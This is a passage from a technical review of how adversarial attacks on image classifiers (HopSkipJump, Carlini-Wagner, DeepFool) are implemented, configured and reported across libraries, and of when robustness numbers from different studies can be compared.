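On ImageNet, Opt Attack's distance was less than half of Boundary Attack's at 5,000 queries but almost twice as large at 20,000, so a study that tested only one budget could have ranked either attack first. On MNIST, HSJA's lead over Boundary Attack nearly disappeared as the budget grew. Its median distance was 2.46 against 6.14 at 1,000 queries, and 1.48 against 1.50 at 20,000.

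These 2019 results cover only the attacks of that time. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, reviewed 20 black-box attacks published since 2019. Seven of them, including HSJA, use only labels. SurFree, a later attack among the seven, can find an adversarial example with 500 queries or fewer. HSJA at its usual settings would have completed at most three iterations by then, so a 500-query budget would suit SurFree but be very short for HSJA. Mahmood and Rathbun also complain that articles introducing new attacks often omit comparisons with other leading methods.

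### Defended and randomised models

HSJA is useful for testing defences because it doesn't need gradients. Chen and colleagues tested it on three defended MNIST networks, with budgets of up to 50,000 queries:

| Defence | Queries | Distance limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 1,000 | L-infinity 0.3 | 86% |
| Defensive distillation | 50,000 | L-infinity 0.3 | 99% |
| Defensive distillation | 2,000 | L2 3.0 | 91% |
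| Region-based classification | 2,000 | L-infinity 0.3 | 82% |
| Region-based classification | 2,000 | L2 3.0 | 93% |
| Adversarial training | 50,000 | L-infinity 0.3 | 11.0% |

Defensive distillation makes gradients vanish but leaves the labels almost as informative as before, so HSJA needed about as many queries as on an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network was much harder to attack. At 50,000 queries, HSJA succeeded on 11.0% of images, reducing the network's accuracy to 87.58%. BIM, a fixed-budget attack that uses gradients, succeeded on only 7.4% at the same distance. A low success rate for HSJA therefore does not necessarily mean that it needs more queries, although 11.0% is only a lower bound on the share of vulnerable images.

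Region-based classification, a defence that labels an image by majority vote over points sampled around it, required a manual change to the attack. Under this defence, an image near the boundary can get different labels on different queries, and one wrong label makes a binary search discard the half of the line that contains the boundary. Chen and colleagues found that HSJA became unstable, so they raised the search threshold θ to 0.01. On MNIST, this is about 220 times the usual L2 value, and it cuts each search from 15 queries to seven.

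The change may also have made the probes longer. MindSpore's code calculates δ from θ, so a threshold 220 times larger gives probes 220 times longer after the first iteration. Longer probes are more likely to reach beyond the zone where the labels are random. If Chen and colleagues' program worked the same way, the longer probes may have helped at least as much as the looser search. On any randomised model, an evaluator should query the final image several times, because a single wrong label could be due to chance.

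HSJA also works on models that have no gradient. Chen and colleagues attacked two random forests (collections of decision trees) on MNIST, after converting every pixel to black or white. With the cut-off at 0.1, about 96% of the adversarial examples were within an L2 distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. With the cut-off at 0.5, HSJA needed 3,000 queries to bring the median distance down to 3 and 25,000 to reach a 99% success rate at that distance. Boundary Attack's median distance was still 5 after 25,000 queries. A researcher using only Boundary Attack would have greatly overestimated the second forest's robustness.

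### Is the attack "hyperparameter-free"?

Chen and colleagues call HSJA "hyperparameter-free" because formulas set the step size, probe length and search threshold. This is an advantage over C&W. The step and probe lengths scale with the current distance, so they adapt when the pixel range changes. Rescaling the logits has no effect because it doesn't change any labels. Either change can ruin a C&W search with a fixed initial constant.

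Their tests on a CIFAR-10 network also support the step-size formula. It did better than three constant step sizes, and somewhat better than formulas in which the step shrank faster or didn't shrink relative to the distance. A grid search over step sizes eventually converged about as fast, but used extra queries at the start. The theoretical support is weaker, because the convergence proof assumes access to the true gradient and covers steps of ‖xₜ − x‖/t^q with q strictly between ½ and 1, whereas the attack uses q = ½.

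The probe length is less settled. Chen and colleagues tried five lengths, from a hundredth to a hundred times their proposed value, and the proposed value gave the most accurate direction on average. But the formula in this test has a factor of 10 that the main formula lacks, so if θ had its usual value, the best probes were ten times as long as the main formula gives.

Library versions differ even more, so two programs with the same B₀ and number of iterations can run noticeably different attacks. Holistic AI sets θ to 0.01/√d for L2, which makes the probes 1% as long as the current distance after the first iteration. That is about 31 times as long as the main formula prescribes on CIFAR-10 and about 1,500 times as long on ImageNet. The looser threshold also shortens the boundary searches to 13 queries on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet. Longer probes may well be better on ImageNet, because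 at an L2 distance of 1 the main formula changes a typical pixel value by less than 0.00000002, which is close to the limit of 32-bit arithmetic.

HopSkipJump would be more fairly described as having "few settings to tune" than as "hyperparameter-free". The published algorithm lists B₀ and the number of iterations as inputs. Its formulas set the step size, but the user must still choose how many queries to use, and the table of medians above shows how much that choice matters. The attack was also changed manually for region-based classification.

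### Starting images and chance

HSJA also needs an adversarial image to start from. For untargeted attacks, Chen and colleagues blended the original with random noise and increased the share of noise until the label changed. For targeted attacks, they started from a test image of the target class. Another passage in their article swaps the two methods. They warn that a targeted attack may get stuck in a bad local minimum because of its starting image. To keep the comparison fair, they gave all the attacks the same starting image.

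Libraries find a starting image in different ways. By default, Foolbox starts Boundary Attack with a blending attack that tries up to 1,000 random directions with 1,000 steps each. HEART and Holistic AI instead draw up to 100 images of pure noise and take the first one with a suitable label. For a targeted attack, the network must give the noise the target label, which is unlikely if it gives most noise images the same few labels. The user can avoid this by supplying a starting image.

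If Holistic AI's program finds no starting image, it returns the original unchanged. A script that measures distances without checking labels would then record a distance of 0, as if the classifier had misclassified the original. This makes the model look less robust than it is, whereas most of the errors described so far make a model look too robust. MindSpore's program instead marks the attack as failed after trying about 1,000 noise images.

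Both the starting image and the probes are random, so two runs with the same settings can return different distances. Fixing the random seed may not prevent this. Holistic AI draws its probes from NumPy's global random generator but creates a new, unseeded generator for the starting image, so the starting image can still vary when NumPy's global seed is set.

The error bars in Chen and colleagues' graphs show the spread between images, so they don't measure how much results vary between repeated runs. An evaluator can measure that variation by repeating the attack on the same images. Keeping the smallest distance for each image gives a tighter upper bound, as it did when Grindstaff and colleagues ran C&W from ten starting points, but the queries from all the runs count towards the total. With 20,000 queries on CIFAR-10, for example, an evaluator can do one run of about 43 iterations or two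 of about 26 each.

### The last step and the recorded distance

The published algorithm ends with a boundary search, but the programs in HEART and Holistic AI stop after the last step, which moves the image away from the boundary. That step is at most 1/√T of the current distance, so the returned distance can be up to 14% too large after 50 iterations and up to 32% too large after ten. One more boundary search removes this excess and takes fewer than 20 queries on CIFAR-10.

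An implementation can also record or minimise the wrong norm. HEART records queries and distances during the attack, but the distances are always L2, even when the attack is minimising L-infinity. A user reported on GitHub that Foolbox's HSJA kept minimising L2 after they had selected L-infinity. The L-infinity distance of an image found by minimising L2 is still a valid upper bound on the minimum L-infinity distance, but probably a loose one.

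## Default settings in attack libraries

Default settings can differ widely between libraries. For C&W, the defaults allow 100 optimisation steps per image in one library and 90,000 in another. Even libraries with the same defaults can return different distances because they implement the attack differently.

### The defaults side by side

The table below lists the default values. Those for AdverTorch, a library for PyTorch models, come from version 0.2.4 of Royal Bank of Canada's *carlini_wagner.py* (2018). Baidu (2019) published the Perceptron module mentioned earlier, and MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner 源代码* has the same four C&W values. The Foolbox and ART values come from the libraries' online documentation.

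| Attack | Source of the values | Settings | Most work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, L2 | Carlini and Wagner's article | 20 search steps of 10,000 iterations; learning rate and initial constant not stated | 200,000 gradient steps |
| C&W, L2 | Carlini's L2 program | 9 search steps of 10,000; rate 0.01; constant 0.001 | 90,000 gradient steps |
| C&W, L2 | Foolbox | 9 search steps of 10,000; rate 0.01; constant 0.001 | 90,000 gradient steps |
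| C&W, L2 | AdverTorch (Royal Bank of Canada) | 9 search steps of 10,000; rate 0.01; constant 0.001 | 90,000 gradient steps |
| C&W, L2 | Baidu, MindSpore | 5 search steps of 1,000; rate 0.005; constant 0.01 | 5,000 gradient steps |
| C&W, L2 | ART | 10 search steps of 10; rate 0.01; constant 0.01 | 100 gradient steps, plus line searches |
| DeepFool | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' article | no step cap; overshoot 0.02 | no limit |
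| DeepFool | *deepfool.py* | cap 50; overshoot 0.02; 10 labels | 500 gradients |
| DeepFool | Foolbox | cap 50; overshoot 0.02; 10 labels | 500 gradients |
| DeepFool | ART | cap 100; overshoot 0.000001; 10 labels | 1,000 gradients |
| HSJA | Chen and colleagues' article | 100 probes in the first estimate | 25,000 queries in the main experiments |
| HSJA | ART | 50 iterations; 100 probes at first, at most 10,000 | about 24,000 queries for gradient estimates |
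| HSJA | MindSpore | 20 iterations; 100 probes at first, at most 1,000 | about 6,200 queries for gradient estimates |

The article omits two settings, so readers cannot reproduce the L2 C&W attack from it alone. The phrase "the authors' code" is also ambiguous, because Carlini's L0 program allows only 1,000 iterations.

The values in Baidu's and MindSpore's programs probably come from early versions of Foolbox. Baidu's code has the same interface as those versions, and so does *attack cw*, an L-infinity program with the same four values. If those versions did use these values, a study that ran C&W "with Foolbox's defaults" may have allowed either 5,000 or 90,000 gradient steps, depending on its date.

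The smaller values matter most on MNIST because many of its pixels are black. At a learning rate of 0.005, 1,000 iterations can move ω by about 5. If the program starts black pixels at about the same ω as Carlini's, they can rise only to about 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1. The search over c is also shorter, and stops at c = 100 instead of 100,000.

ART's documentation recommends C&W as one of the primary attacks for testing defences, but the default run allows even fewer iterations, only ten per search step. ART also adjusts the step length with a line search of up to five halvings and five doublings, so each iteration may make more progress than an Adam iteration. Still, a user would have to raise the iteration count 900-fold to match the number Foolbox allows.

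By default, ART's L-infinity version of C&W doubles c from 0.00001 up to a limit of 20, which gives 21 values, and again runs ten iterations for each. *attack cw* instead searches over c in five steps, starting from 0.01. A study that mentions only "the C&W attack in L-infinity" could have used either method.

### Equal values in unequal programs

AdverTorch copies all four C&W values from Carlini's program, but the two programs stop early under different conditions. Carlini's program ends a search step if the objective has fallen by less than 0.01% since the last check. AdverTorch's threshold is 0.0001%, so it continues through slow progress that would end the step in Carlini's program. Both sum the objective over the whole batch, while Baidu's program applies the 0.01% rule to one image at a time. Foolbox's documentation describes the early-stopping option as ending the inner search once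 it has found an adversarial example, which would be a different rule.

The programs also handle failed attacks differently. When an attack fails, AdverTorch returns the original image, which can produce the same false distance of 0 as in Holistic AI's HSJA program. If the user supplies no labels, AdverTorch attacks the network's predicted label, even when that label is wrong. It also accepts a loss function as an argument but warns that the argument has no effect and uses its own, so a methods section could list a loss function that the attack never used.

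If someone strengthens the attack by using ten or more search steps and every step before the last fails, Carlini's program uses c = 10¹⁰ in the last step, while Baidu's uses infinity. The gradient in Baidu's program is then infinite or undefined, so Adam cannot compute a valid update and the last search step is wasted. This never happens with the default of five search steps.

### How AttackBench compared the libraries

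In the largest comparison of attack implementations, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations from six libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, AdvLib, ART, Torchattacks and DeepRobust) and from the original authors' code. They ran all 102, untargeted, on five CIFAR-10 networks with the full test set, then ran 35 of the better ones on four ImageNet networks with 5,000 images. These runs add up to 650, although the article gives a total of 815.

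AttackBench wraps each network in a program that counts forward passes (computing the outputs) and backward passes (computing a gradient). After 2,000 passes on an image, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, which effectively stops the attack without changing its code. The wrapper also records the closest adversarial example that the attack tries, because some implementations return their last image instead of their best.

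The optimality score compares an attack with the best result of all the attacks together. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any attack found. They call the largest of these distances ε₀, so the pooled attacks bring accuracy down to zero at ε₀. The score is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the accuracy on unchanged images, A is the area under the attack's curve of robust accuracy between 0 and ε₀, and A* is the same area for the pooled attacks. An attack that always finds the smallest known distance scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%. The overall score is the mean over the networks.

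Suppose that the pooled results for the five images in the first section's table are their true distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0. Then ε₀ is 2.0 and A* is 0.7. The badly set attack has an area of 0.88, so it scores 1.12/1.3, or 86%. If the smallest distance for image E were 1.0 instead of 2.0, the same attack would score only 64%, although its own results would be unchanged. A few very robust images can therefore make a mediocre attack look good, and a score of 86% doesn't mean that the distances are 14% too long. Scores can also change because AttackBench recalculates them whenever a new attack finds smaller distances.

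### The C&W and DeepFool results

The published results for these two attacks cover only the five CIFAR-10 networks. The first is undefended, and the second has a certified defence, with mathematical guarantees. The third uses confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which aims to resist unfamiliar attacks. The fourth uses k-winners-take-all, which disrupts the gradients, and the fifth combines adversarial training with data augmentation. The table gives L2 optimality scores in per cent, with success rates in brackets. The last column gives means calculated from the five scores.

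| Implementation | Undefended | Certified | Calibrated | k-winners | Augmented | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, AdvLib | 96.0 (100) | 58.2 (88.1) | 81.3 (100) | 79.0 (94.8) | 94.4 (99.9) | 81.8 |
| C&W, Foolbox | 95.8 (100) | 58.3 (99.6) | 77.0 (100) | 67.3 (99.3) | 94.4 (100) | 78.6 |
| C&W, CleverHans | 95.5 (100) | 44.0 (76.3) | 95.2 (100) | 61.2 (59.8) | 95.5 (99.2) | 78.3 |
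| C&W, ART | 84.8 (99.5) | 46.6 (71.5) | 88.6 (99.4) | 58.0 (36.9) | 68.8 (61.2) | 69.4 |
| C&W, Torchattacks | 65.3 (100) | 60.3 (73.1) | 44.8 (100) | 69.3 (51.4) | 84.4 (72.9) | 64.8 |
| DeepFool, original | 67.2 (96.3) | 58.0 (83.9) | 27.1 (95.5) | 1.2 (91.9) | 50.0 (94.9) | 40.7 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | 67.2 (100) | 57.6 (92.8) | 27.1 (100) | 0.9 (100) | 50.0 (100) | 40.6 |
| DeepFool, ART | 47.9 (78.1) | 44.9 (78.8) | 19.8 (80.6) | 0.8 (92.6) | 48.1 (94.5) | 32.3 |

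No library's C&W implementation is the best on every network. Torchattacks has the lowest mean score but the highest score on the certified network. CleverHans leads on two of the defended networks and comes last on the certified one. For L-infinity C&W, AdvLib and ART have almost the same mean, 63.0% and 62.4%, but on the calibrated network AdvLib scores 0.6% and ART 61.7%.

An attack can have a high success rate and still score poorly. Foolbox's DeepFool succeeded on every image against the k-winners network but scored 0.9%. Nearly all of its adversarial examples must have been further from the original images than ε₀, the largest distance that the pooled attacks needed for any image.

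The benchmark stores both the image that the attack returned and the closest adversarial example it tried. It computes the score from the closest example but appears to compute the success rate from the returned image. That would explain how the original DeepFool program and Foolbox's version can have identical scores on three networks but different success rates. When the network already mislabels an image, *deepfool.py* tries to change the wrong label and may return an image that the network labels correctly. That would count as a failure in the success rate, but the score doesn't suffer because the original image still counts as an error at distance 0. On all five networks, the original program failed on fewer images than the network already mislabels, which is consistent with this explanation. Anyone who uses a library directly gets only the returned image, so the score can make a program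 that returns the wrong image look better than it is in practice.

Some rows are harder to explain. For example, Torchattacks' version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward pass on the undefended network. It succeeded on 5.2% of images, presumably those the network already mislabels. Its score should be close to zero by the formula, but the table lists 66.2%.

### Was it the settings or the code?

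Cinà and colleagues say they used the libraries' default settings, except for C&W. Most C&W implementations allow 10,000 iterations per search step, so the researchers shortened the runs to fit into 2,000 passes. The C&W scores therefore don't measure the libraries' performance at the defaults in the first table. ART's version, for instance, used almost exactly 2,000 passes on every network, far more than 100 simple gradient steps would need.

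The DeepFool runs may also have differed from the defaults. With 50 steps and ten labels, Foolbox needs at most 500 gradients per image, but AttackBench counted 997 backward passes on the certified network. ART needs at most 1,000 gradients, but AttackBench counted 1,666 backward passes. Either the benchmark used higher step caps or the libraries calculate some gradients more than once.

Some differences between libraries come from settings the user can change, and others from how the attack is coded. Cinà and colleagues found that versions of APGD differ in the number of random starts and the loss function, both of which the user can set. They also found that some implementations of C&W calculate the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one. ART's L2 version fits this description, since it made about three backward passes for every forward pass,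 while the other four libraries made one. ART therefore completes fewer optimisation steps under a limit of 2,000 passes. Without a limit, the extra passes would only make it slower.

Torchattacks' low C&W scores on the undefended and calibrated networks may be due to short runs. It made 201 and 230 backward passes on these networks, respectively, while CleverHans made 1,000 on each. A setting, an early-stopping rule or both could explain the lower counts.

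For DeepFool, the score differences seem more clearly due to settings. The original program and Foolbox have the same documented defaults, and their scores differ by at most 0.4 points on any network. ART, which has a much smaller default overshoot, scores up to 19 points lower. However, ART's version also used up its 2,000 passes on three networks, so the overshoot may not be the only cause. A test to isolate the effect of settings would run every library with the same values, then run one library with each set of values. The AttackBench results don't include such a test.

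### Faults in the code

Cinà and colleagues announce five programming errors and describe three:

- The original code for Brendel and colleagues' attack crashes if any image in the batch is still correctly classified after initialisation.
- Torchattacks' DeepFool crashes on a batch if one of its labels equals the number of classes. The published results contain no row for this implementation.
- Foolbox's L0 version of FMN, another minimum-norm attack, crashes during its projection step.

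Only AdvLib lets the user set a separate distance limit for each image in a fixed-budget attack. Returning the wrong image at the end of a run is more dangerous than crashing, because the program still produces a plausible number and the error is harder to notice.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise the same tests of 102 attack implementations on two datasets and nine networks. They connect the tests with the European AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust, and warn that a certificate may be worthless if the attack used for certification is weak. They advise auditing an implementation before relying on it.

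The summary also credits one score to the wrong implementation. It compares 90.9% for AdvLib's APGD in the L1 norm with 26% for ART's, but the 2024 article credits the 90.9% to the original code. The article's results for single networks support this, with averages of about 91% for the original code of APGD-ℓ1, a variant made for this norm, and about 81% for AdvLib's APGD. ART's version still trails AdvLib's, but by about 55 points rather than 65.

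### The case for a reference implementation

The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* argues that a model's high accuracy under attack may be due to either a robust model or a weak implementation of the attack. CleverHans was intended to prevent this problem by providing shared implementations. If every study used the same implementation, a weak one could not explain differences between their results.

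The library has strict version rules to keep benchmark results comparable. Its version numbers have three parts, and any bug fix that changes a benchmark result must raise the first. Researchers should compare results only if the first parts match. A study that compares its results with earlier ones should preferably use exactly the same version as the earlier work, while other studies should use the latest release. Every study should state the version, the attacks and their parameter values. Researchers also have to describe how they prepared their data, since the library leaves that to them.

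This is a good argument for shared code, but the developers go too far when they say that researchers who use CleverHans can be sure that high accuracy means a robust model. In AttackBench, CleverHans's C&W came close to the best known attack on the undefended network, with a score of 95.5%, but fell far short of it on the certified network, with a score of 44.0%.

The report names the parameters of C&W and DeepFool but doesn't give their default values. If a study cites the report and lists only "default parameters", readers have to look up the values in the source code of the version the study used.

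### "Original" settings from two sources

Croce and Hein ran C&W with 20 "restarts", 10,000 iterations, a learning rate of 0.01 and an initial constant of 0.001, which they describe as the settings of the original paper and its code. The 20 must come from the paper, because Carlini's code uses nine search steps over c. The learning rate and initial constant must come from the code, because the paper gives neither. Croce and Hein ran the CleverHans implementation rather than Carlini's code. The term "restarts" is also ambiguous, because it often means new random starting points rather than search steps over c.

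These settings allow 200,000 gradient steps, while the "original" settings of Rony and colleagues allow 90,000 and use an initial c ten times larger. Neither set exactly matches the article or Carlini's program.

Croce and Hein's mixture of settings does little harm because they report the values. Their DeepFool run is harder to repeat. They name Foolbox as the source but give neither the maximum number of steps nor the overshoot, so a reader can't tell whether more steps might have helped on the images where DeepFool failed.

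Documentation can also confuse Carlini and Wagner's article with Carlini's program. ART's documentation cites the article for the claim that the initial constant is unimportant in a long search, but that claim comes from a comment in the program. It also attributes to Carlini and Wagner an upper bound for c of 10e10, which means 10¹¹ in most programming languages, while Carlini's program uses 10¹⁰. This error is probably harmless, since both numbers are far above any useful c.

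### What a methods section has to state

Because the settings trade strength against speed, as Carlini notes in the guide to the released code, a reader who doesn't know them can't tell how much strength the authors gave up. To make a run repeatable, a methods section should state:

- **The program:** the library, its exact version and the name of the attack class, or the precise revision of the authors' code. Any local changes belong here too.
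- **The task:** the norm, whether the attack is targeted, how the authors chose the target labels, and whether an untargeted attack starts from the true label or the predicted one.
- **Every setting, including those left at their defaults:** for C&W, the search steps, iterations, learning rate, initial constant, confidence and early-stopping rule; for DeepFool, the step cap, overshoot and number of labels; for HSJA, the iterations, both evaluation counts and the starting images.
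- **The input:** the pixel range, any normalisation, and whether the attack measures distance before or after it.
- **The images:** which ones the authors attacked, preferably as a list of indices. AttackBench identifies each image by a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so that later users can check that they have the same ones.
- **The work done:** forward and backward passes per image, or queries for HSJA. An iteration count alone hides extra passes for line searches, restarts and separate gradients.
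- **The result:** whether the distance belongs to the returned image or the best one found, how many attacks failed, and how the failures enter the mean or median.
- **Batch size and random seeds,** wherever the program's results depend on them.

For C&W, this takes only a few sentences. An invented example might read:

> We ran the untargeted L2 C&W attack from AdverTorch 0.2.4 against the true labels of the first 1,000 test images, in batches of 100. We used nine search steps of at most 10,000 iterations, a learning rate of 0.01, an initial constant of 0.001, confidence 0 and the library's early-stopping rule. Pixels ranged from 0 to 1, and the model normalised them internally. We checked the label of every returned image. The attack failed on four images, and we set their distances to infinity when calculating the median. The attack averaged 31,000 forward and 31,000 backward passes per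 image.

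## When two robustness numbers can be compared

Someone who has the full list of settings can repeat a run, but the number may still be a poor guide to which of two models is more robust. A comparison raises three separate questions:

1. Can another researcher repeat each run and get the same number, apart from chance?
2. Did both models go through the same procedure?
3. Does the higher number belong to the more robust model?

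Readers who want to choose between models need to know which is more robust, so comparability should depend on whether they can tell this from the numbers. Two robustness numbers are comparable if they estimate the same quantity and the known limits on their errors guarantee that the model with the higher number also has the higher true value. Estimates of the same quantity share the same norm and pixel scale, the same statistic (such as the median distance, or robust accuracy at a stated distance), the same attack goal (targeted or untargeted) and the same population of images.

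### The case for published settings

The argument for reusing published settings has four premises:

1. A measured distance depends on the model, the images, the code and the settings.
2. We can credit a difference between two measured distances to the models only if everything else is equal.
3. Research groups that do not coordinate need a common reference, and published settings supply one.
4. Published settings limit a defender's freedom to pick a weak attack.

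Studies often assume that equal settings are enough to make robustness numbers comparable. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cuts the attack from 100 steps to 40, leaves out one of the usual attacks and uses a quarter of the test images on CIFAR-10. It argues that these changes do not affect comparisons between its models, because all of them are evaluated with the same settings.

A measured distance also depends on chance. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) examined a platform meant to compare attacks and defences under uniform conditions. Carlini ran the platform's version of the one-step attack FGSM 16 times and got a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Two single runs would have to differ by about 19 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Researchers can easily address this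 problem by repeating the runs and reporting the spread.

### Equal settings, unequal gaps

A more serious objection is that the same settings can produce different attack gaps on different models. Suppose model A has a true distance of 1.0 and model B has 1.2. The same attack with the same settings overestimates the distance by 50% on A and 10% on B, so it finds distances of 1.50 and 1.32. A now looks 14% more robust than B, although B is 20% more robust.

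Only the models differed, so the difference in results is due to them. That difference reflects how hard each model is to fool with this particular attack, which is not the same as robustness. Using the same published settings for both models removes one source of error, but we still don't know whether the remaining error is small enough to compare their robustness.

We can calculate how small it must be. Let d be a model's true distance, m the distance the attack finds, and g the gap as a fraction of d, so that m = (1 + g)d. If no gap exceeds G, then d lies between m/(1 + G) and m. Model A is certainly more robust than model B only if A's lowest possible distance exceeds B's highest:

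m_A / (1 + G) > m_B, or m_A > (1 + G) · m_B.

If A's lead is smaller, the attack may have had the largest gap on A and none on B, and B would then be at least as robust as A. In the example, G is 50%, so A's measured distance would have to exceed 1.98 to show that A is more robust.

Each number is an upper bound on its model's true distance, so the ranking can be wrong only if the higher number is an overestimate. An evaluator with spare computing time should therefore use it to attack the model with the higher number.

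The rule also holds for means and medians, provided that the bound applies to every image and the attack never fails. For robust accuracy, the rule requires measurements at two distances, because A's true robust accuracy at ε is at least its measured robust accuracy at (1 + G)ε. If G is 20%, A's measured accuracy at a distance of 0.6 must exceed B's at 0.5 to show that A is more robust at 0.5.

Nobody knows G for a large network. A stronger attack can show that a gap is at least a certain size, but putting an upper limit on it requires a proof that no closer adversarial example exists. Readers can use the rule to work out how large an error would overturn a ranking. For example, a 10% lead is safe only if the gap on the leading model is below 10%.

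In the reversal on two defended MNIST networks described in the first section, C&W's median for the leading network was only 17% higher than for the other, but at least 182% too high. Brendel and colleagues found the same reversal with targeted attacks. C&W's medians for the two networks were 4.79 and 4.06, while their own attack's were 1.70 and 2.31. Tuning C&W over 96 settings did not prevent either reversal.

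### How often the order changes

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, compared 42 image networks at an L2 distance of 0.25, using the same images and attack settings for all of them. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that kept their label under a fixed-budget attack, for five of the networks:

| Network | 10 steps | 100 steps |
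|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 81.6 | 80.5 |
| DeiT3 ViT-B/16 | 74.0 | 55.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | 55.5 | 28.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 39.8 | 38.1 |

ConvNeXt-Small leads ResNet-18 by almost 16 points after 10 steps and trails it by 10 points after 100. Huang and colleagues list such figures for eleven networks, and eight of the 55 possible pairs change order.

The score from a short attack gives no warning. In their main test, which follows the correct label's lead over one fixed wrong label, the rank correlation between the score after 10 steps and the later fall was −0.006. A comparison with a single gradient step is much more informative. If D₁ is the amount by which one step reduces the lead, D₁₀ the reduction after 10 steps, and L the reduction that the gradient at the original image predicts, they calculate

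drift = (D₁₀ − D₁) / L.

On a linear model, one step would be enough and the drift would be zero. A large drift suggests that the attack has to follow a curved path and may not have finished. The median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later fall. Seventeen networks lost at least 20 points when the attack ran for 200 steps. Running the longer attack on only the 11 networks with the largest drift would have found 11 of these 17, compared with five for the 11 networks with the highest scores.

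Most of these networks had no defence. Huang and colleagues also tested four networks built to be robust, and none of them lost any accuracy between 10 and 200 steps at this distance. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* may therefore be right that 40 steps were enough for its models. Its other justification, that additional steps seldom break the surviving images, is the relevant one because it concerns the gap. Running 100 steps on a few hundred of the images would test that claim.

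Evidence from reinforcement learning also suggests that no single attack setting suits every defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tests six defended agents against 432 settings of one attack. The strongest 5% of settings against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. A single published setting would probably have been strong against some of these agents and weak against others.

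### Which published settings?

A common reference has to be one reference, but the published values for C&W range from 100 to 200,000 gradient steps. Individual studies add many more choices:

- *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) uses nine C&W search steps of 500 iterations at a learning rate of 0.01, and 100 steps for DeepFool.
- *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (2018) also allows DeepFool 100 steps, with an overshoot of 0.02.
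- *Hardening Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Cascades* (2018) uses an attack that appears to be a variant of C&W. Its initial constant ranges from 0.001 to 0.3 and its iterations from 5 to 1,000, depending on the dataset and the attacker's access. The choice was a compromise between the success rate and how the pictures looked.

A later study could reuse any of these settings and accurately describe them as published, but some would be poor choices. The bit-plane study used its C&W setting on MNIST, where 500 iterations at a learning rate of 0.01 would leave black pixels almost black if the program initializes them as Carlini's does. Its DeepFool runs also failed on some MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images, even though the attack had no distance limit.

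If researchers all used one version, such as the defaults in a particular release of one library, both models would go through the same procedure. This convention could be useful even if that version weren't the best choice, but it would not limit the gap.

The usual values are also old. Carlini and Wagner developed their attack on a small MNIST network, a small CIFAR-10 network and Inception v3, and tested it on distilled networks. Carlini and colleagues warn in their 2019 guidelines that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough. Researchers fitted those settings to the defences of the time, so the settings may work badly or fail on a new one. The guidelines recommend starting with C&W for L2 and then tuning it for the defence in question. They describe DeepFool as useful, but more error-prone than simply running a gradient-based attack for many iterations.

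Age alone is not a reason to reject a setting. A new network may be as easy to attack as the old ones, in which case the old values will work, but the evaluator has to check this for each model.

### What the defender can still choose

People who publish a defence benefit if the attack in their evaluation is weak. If they can choose the settings freely, they can weaken the attack, either deliberately or by stopping the search for better settings too soon. Published settings remove some of this freedom, and reviewers can easily see any departure from them. The same applies to studies of attacks. Chen and colleagues ran the attacks competing with HSJA with the settings suggested in each attack's public code, which makes it harder to accuse them of weakening those attacks.

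The defender can still adapt the model to the settings. Suppose that a group trains ten versions of a network, all with a true distance of 1.0, and the published attack overestimates that distance by 5% to 50%, depending on the version. If the group keeps the version with the highest measured distance, it will report 1.50, although that version is no more robust than the others. Carlini and colleagues describe a related danger in adversarial training, where a model can overfit to the attack used in training, so a test with the same attack overestimates its robustness.

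Published settings are therefore more useful as a minimum. The defender first runs the attacks with these settings, then adds stronger attacks and keeps the smallest valid distance for each image. The extra attacks can only lower the distances, so they cannot make the defence look better. The minimum still prevents a defender from choosing a weaker attack than everyone else.

### Four hard cases

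Suppose two studies run the same five-step C&W search from 0.001, with one storing pixels from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 255. Both runs are repeatable, but the difference in scale makes them different procedures, and the second attack may fail on every image, as in the earlier example. Dividing its distances by 255 afterwards can't repair a failed search. That conversion is usually enough for DeepFool and HSJA, because their steps adapt to the scale.

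Two medians can also be in different units. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports the median squared L2 distance divided by the number of values in the image. On that scale, HSJA's median distance of 0.13 on CIFAR-10 would be 0.13²/3,072, or about 0.0000055. Multiplying such a median by 3,072 and taking the square root converts it back to an L2 distance. This does not work for a mean, because the mean of the squared distances is not the square of the mean distance.

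Fifty iterations of HSJA can use 500 or about 24,000 queries for gradient estimates, depending on the evaluation counts. Comparing results from two such runs may still be informative. Suppose the short run gives model A a distance of 0.5 and the long run gives model B 0.9. B is more robust unless the long run overestimated its distance by at least 80%. If the short run had given A 0.9 and the long run had given B 0.5, we would have little reason to believe that A was more robust.

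Using the same procedure is thus neither sufficient nor always necessary for a valid comparison, but it does make results easier to interpret. Cinà and colleagues name three inconsistencies in the field: unfair computing budgets, the choice of models and metrics, and the correctness of attack implementations.

Two studies that run the same attack on different test images can get different robust accuracies by chance. If n randomly chosen images give a robust accuracy of p, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% accuracy, chance could produce a difference of 4 percentage points between two studies with 1,000 images each, and 14 points between two with 100 each. Testing both models on the same images removes much of this noise.

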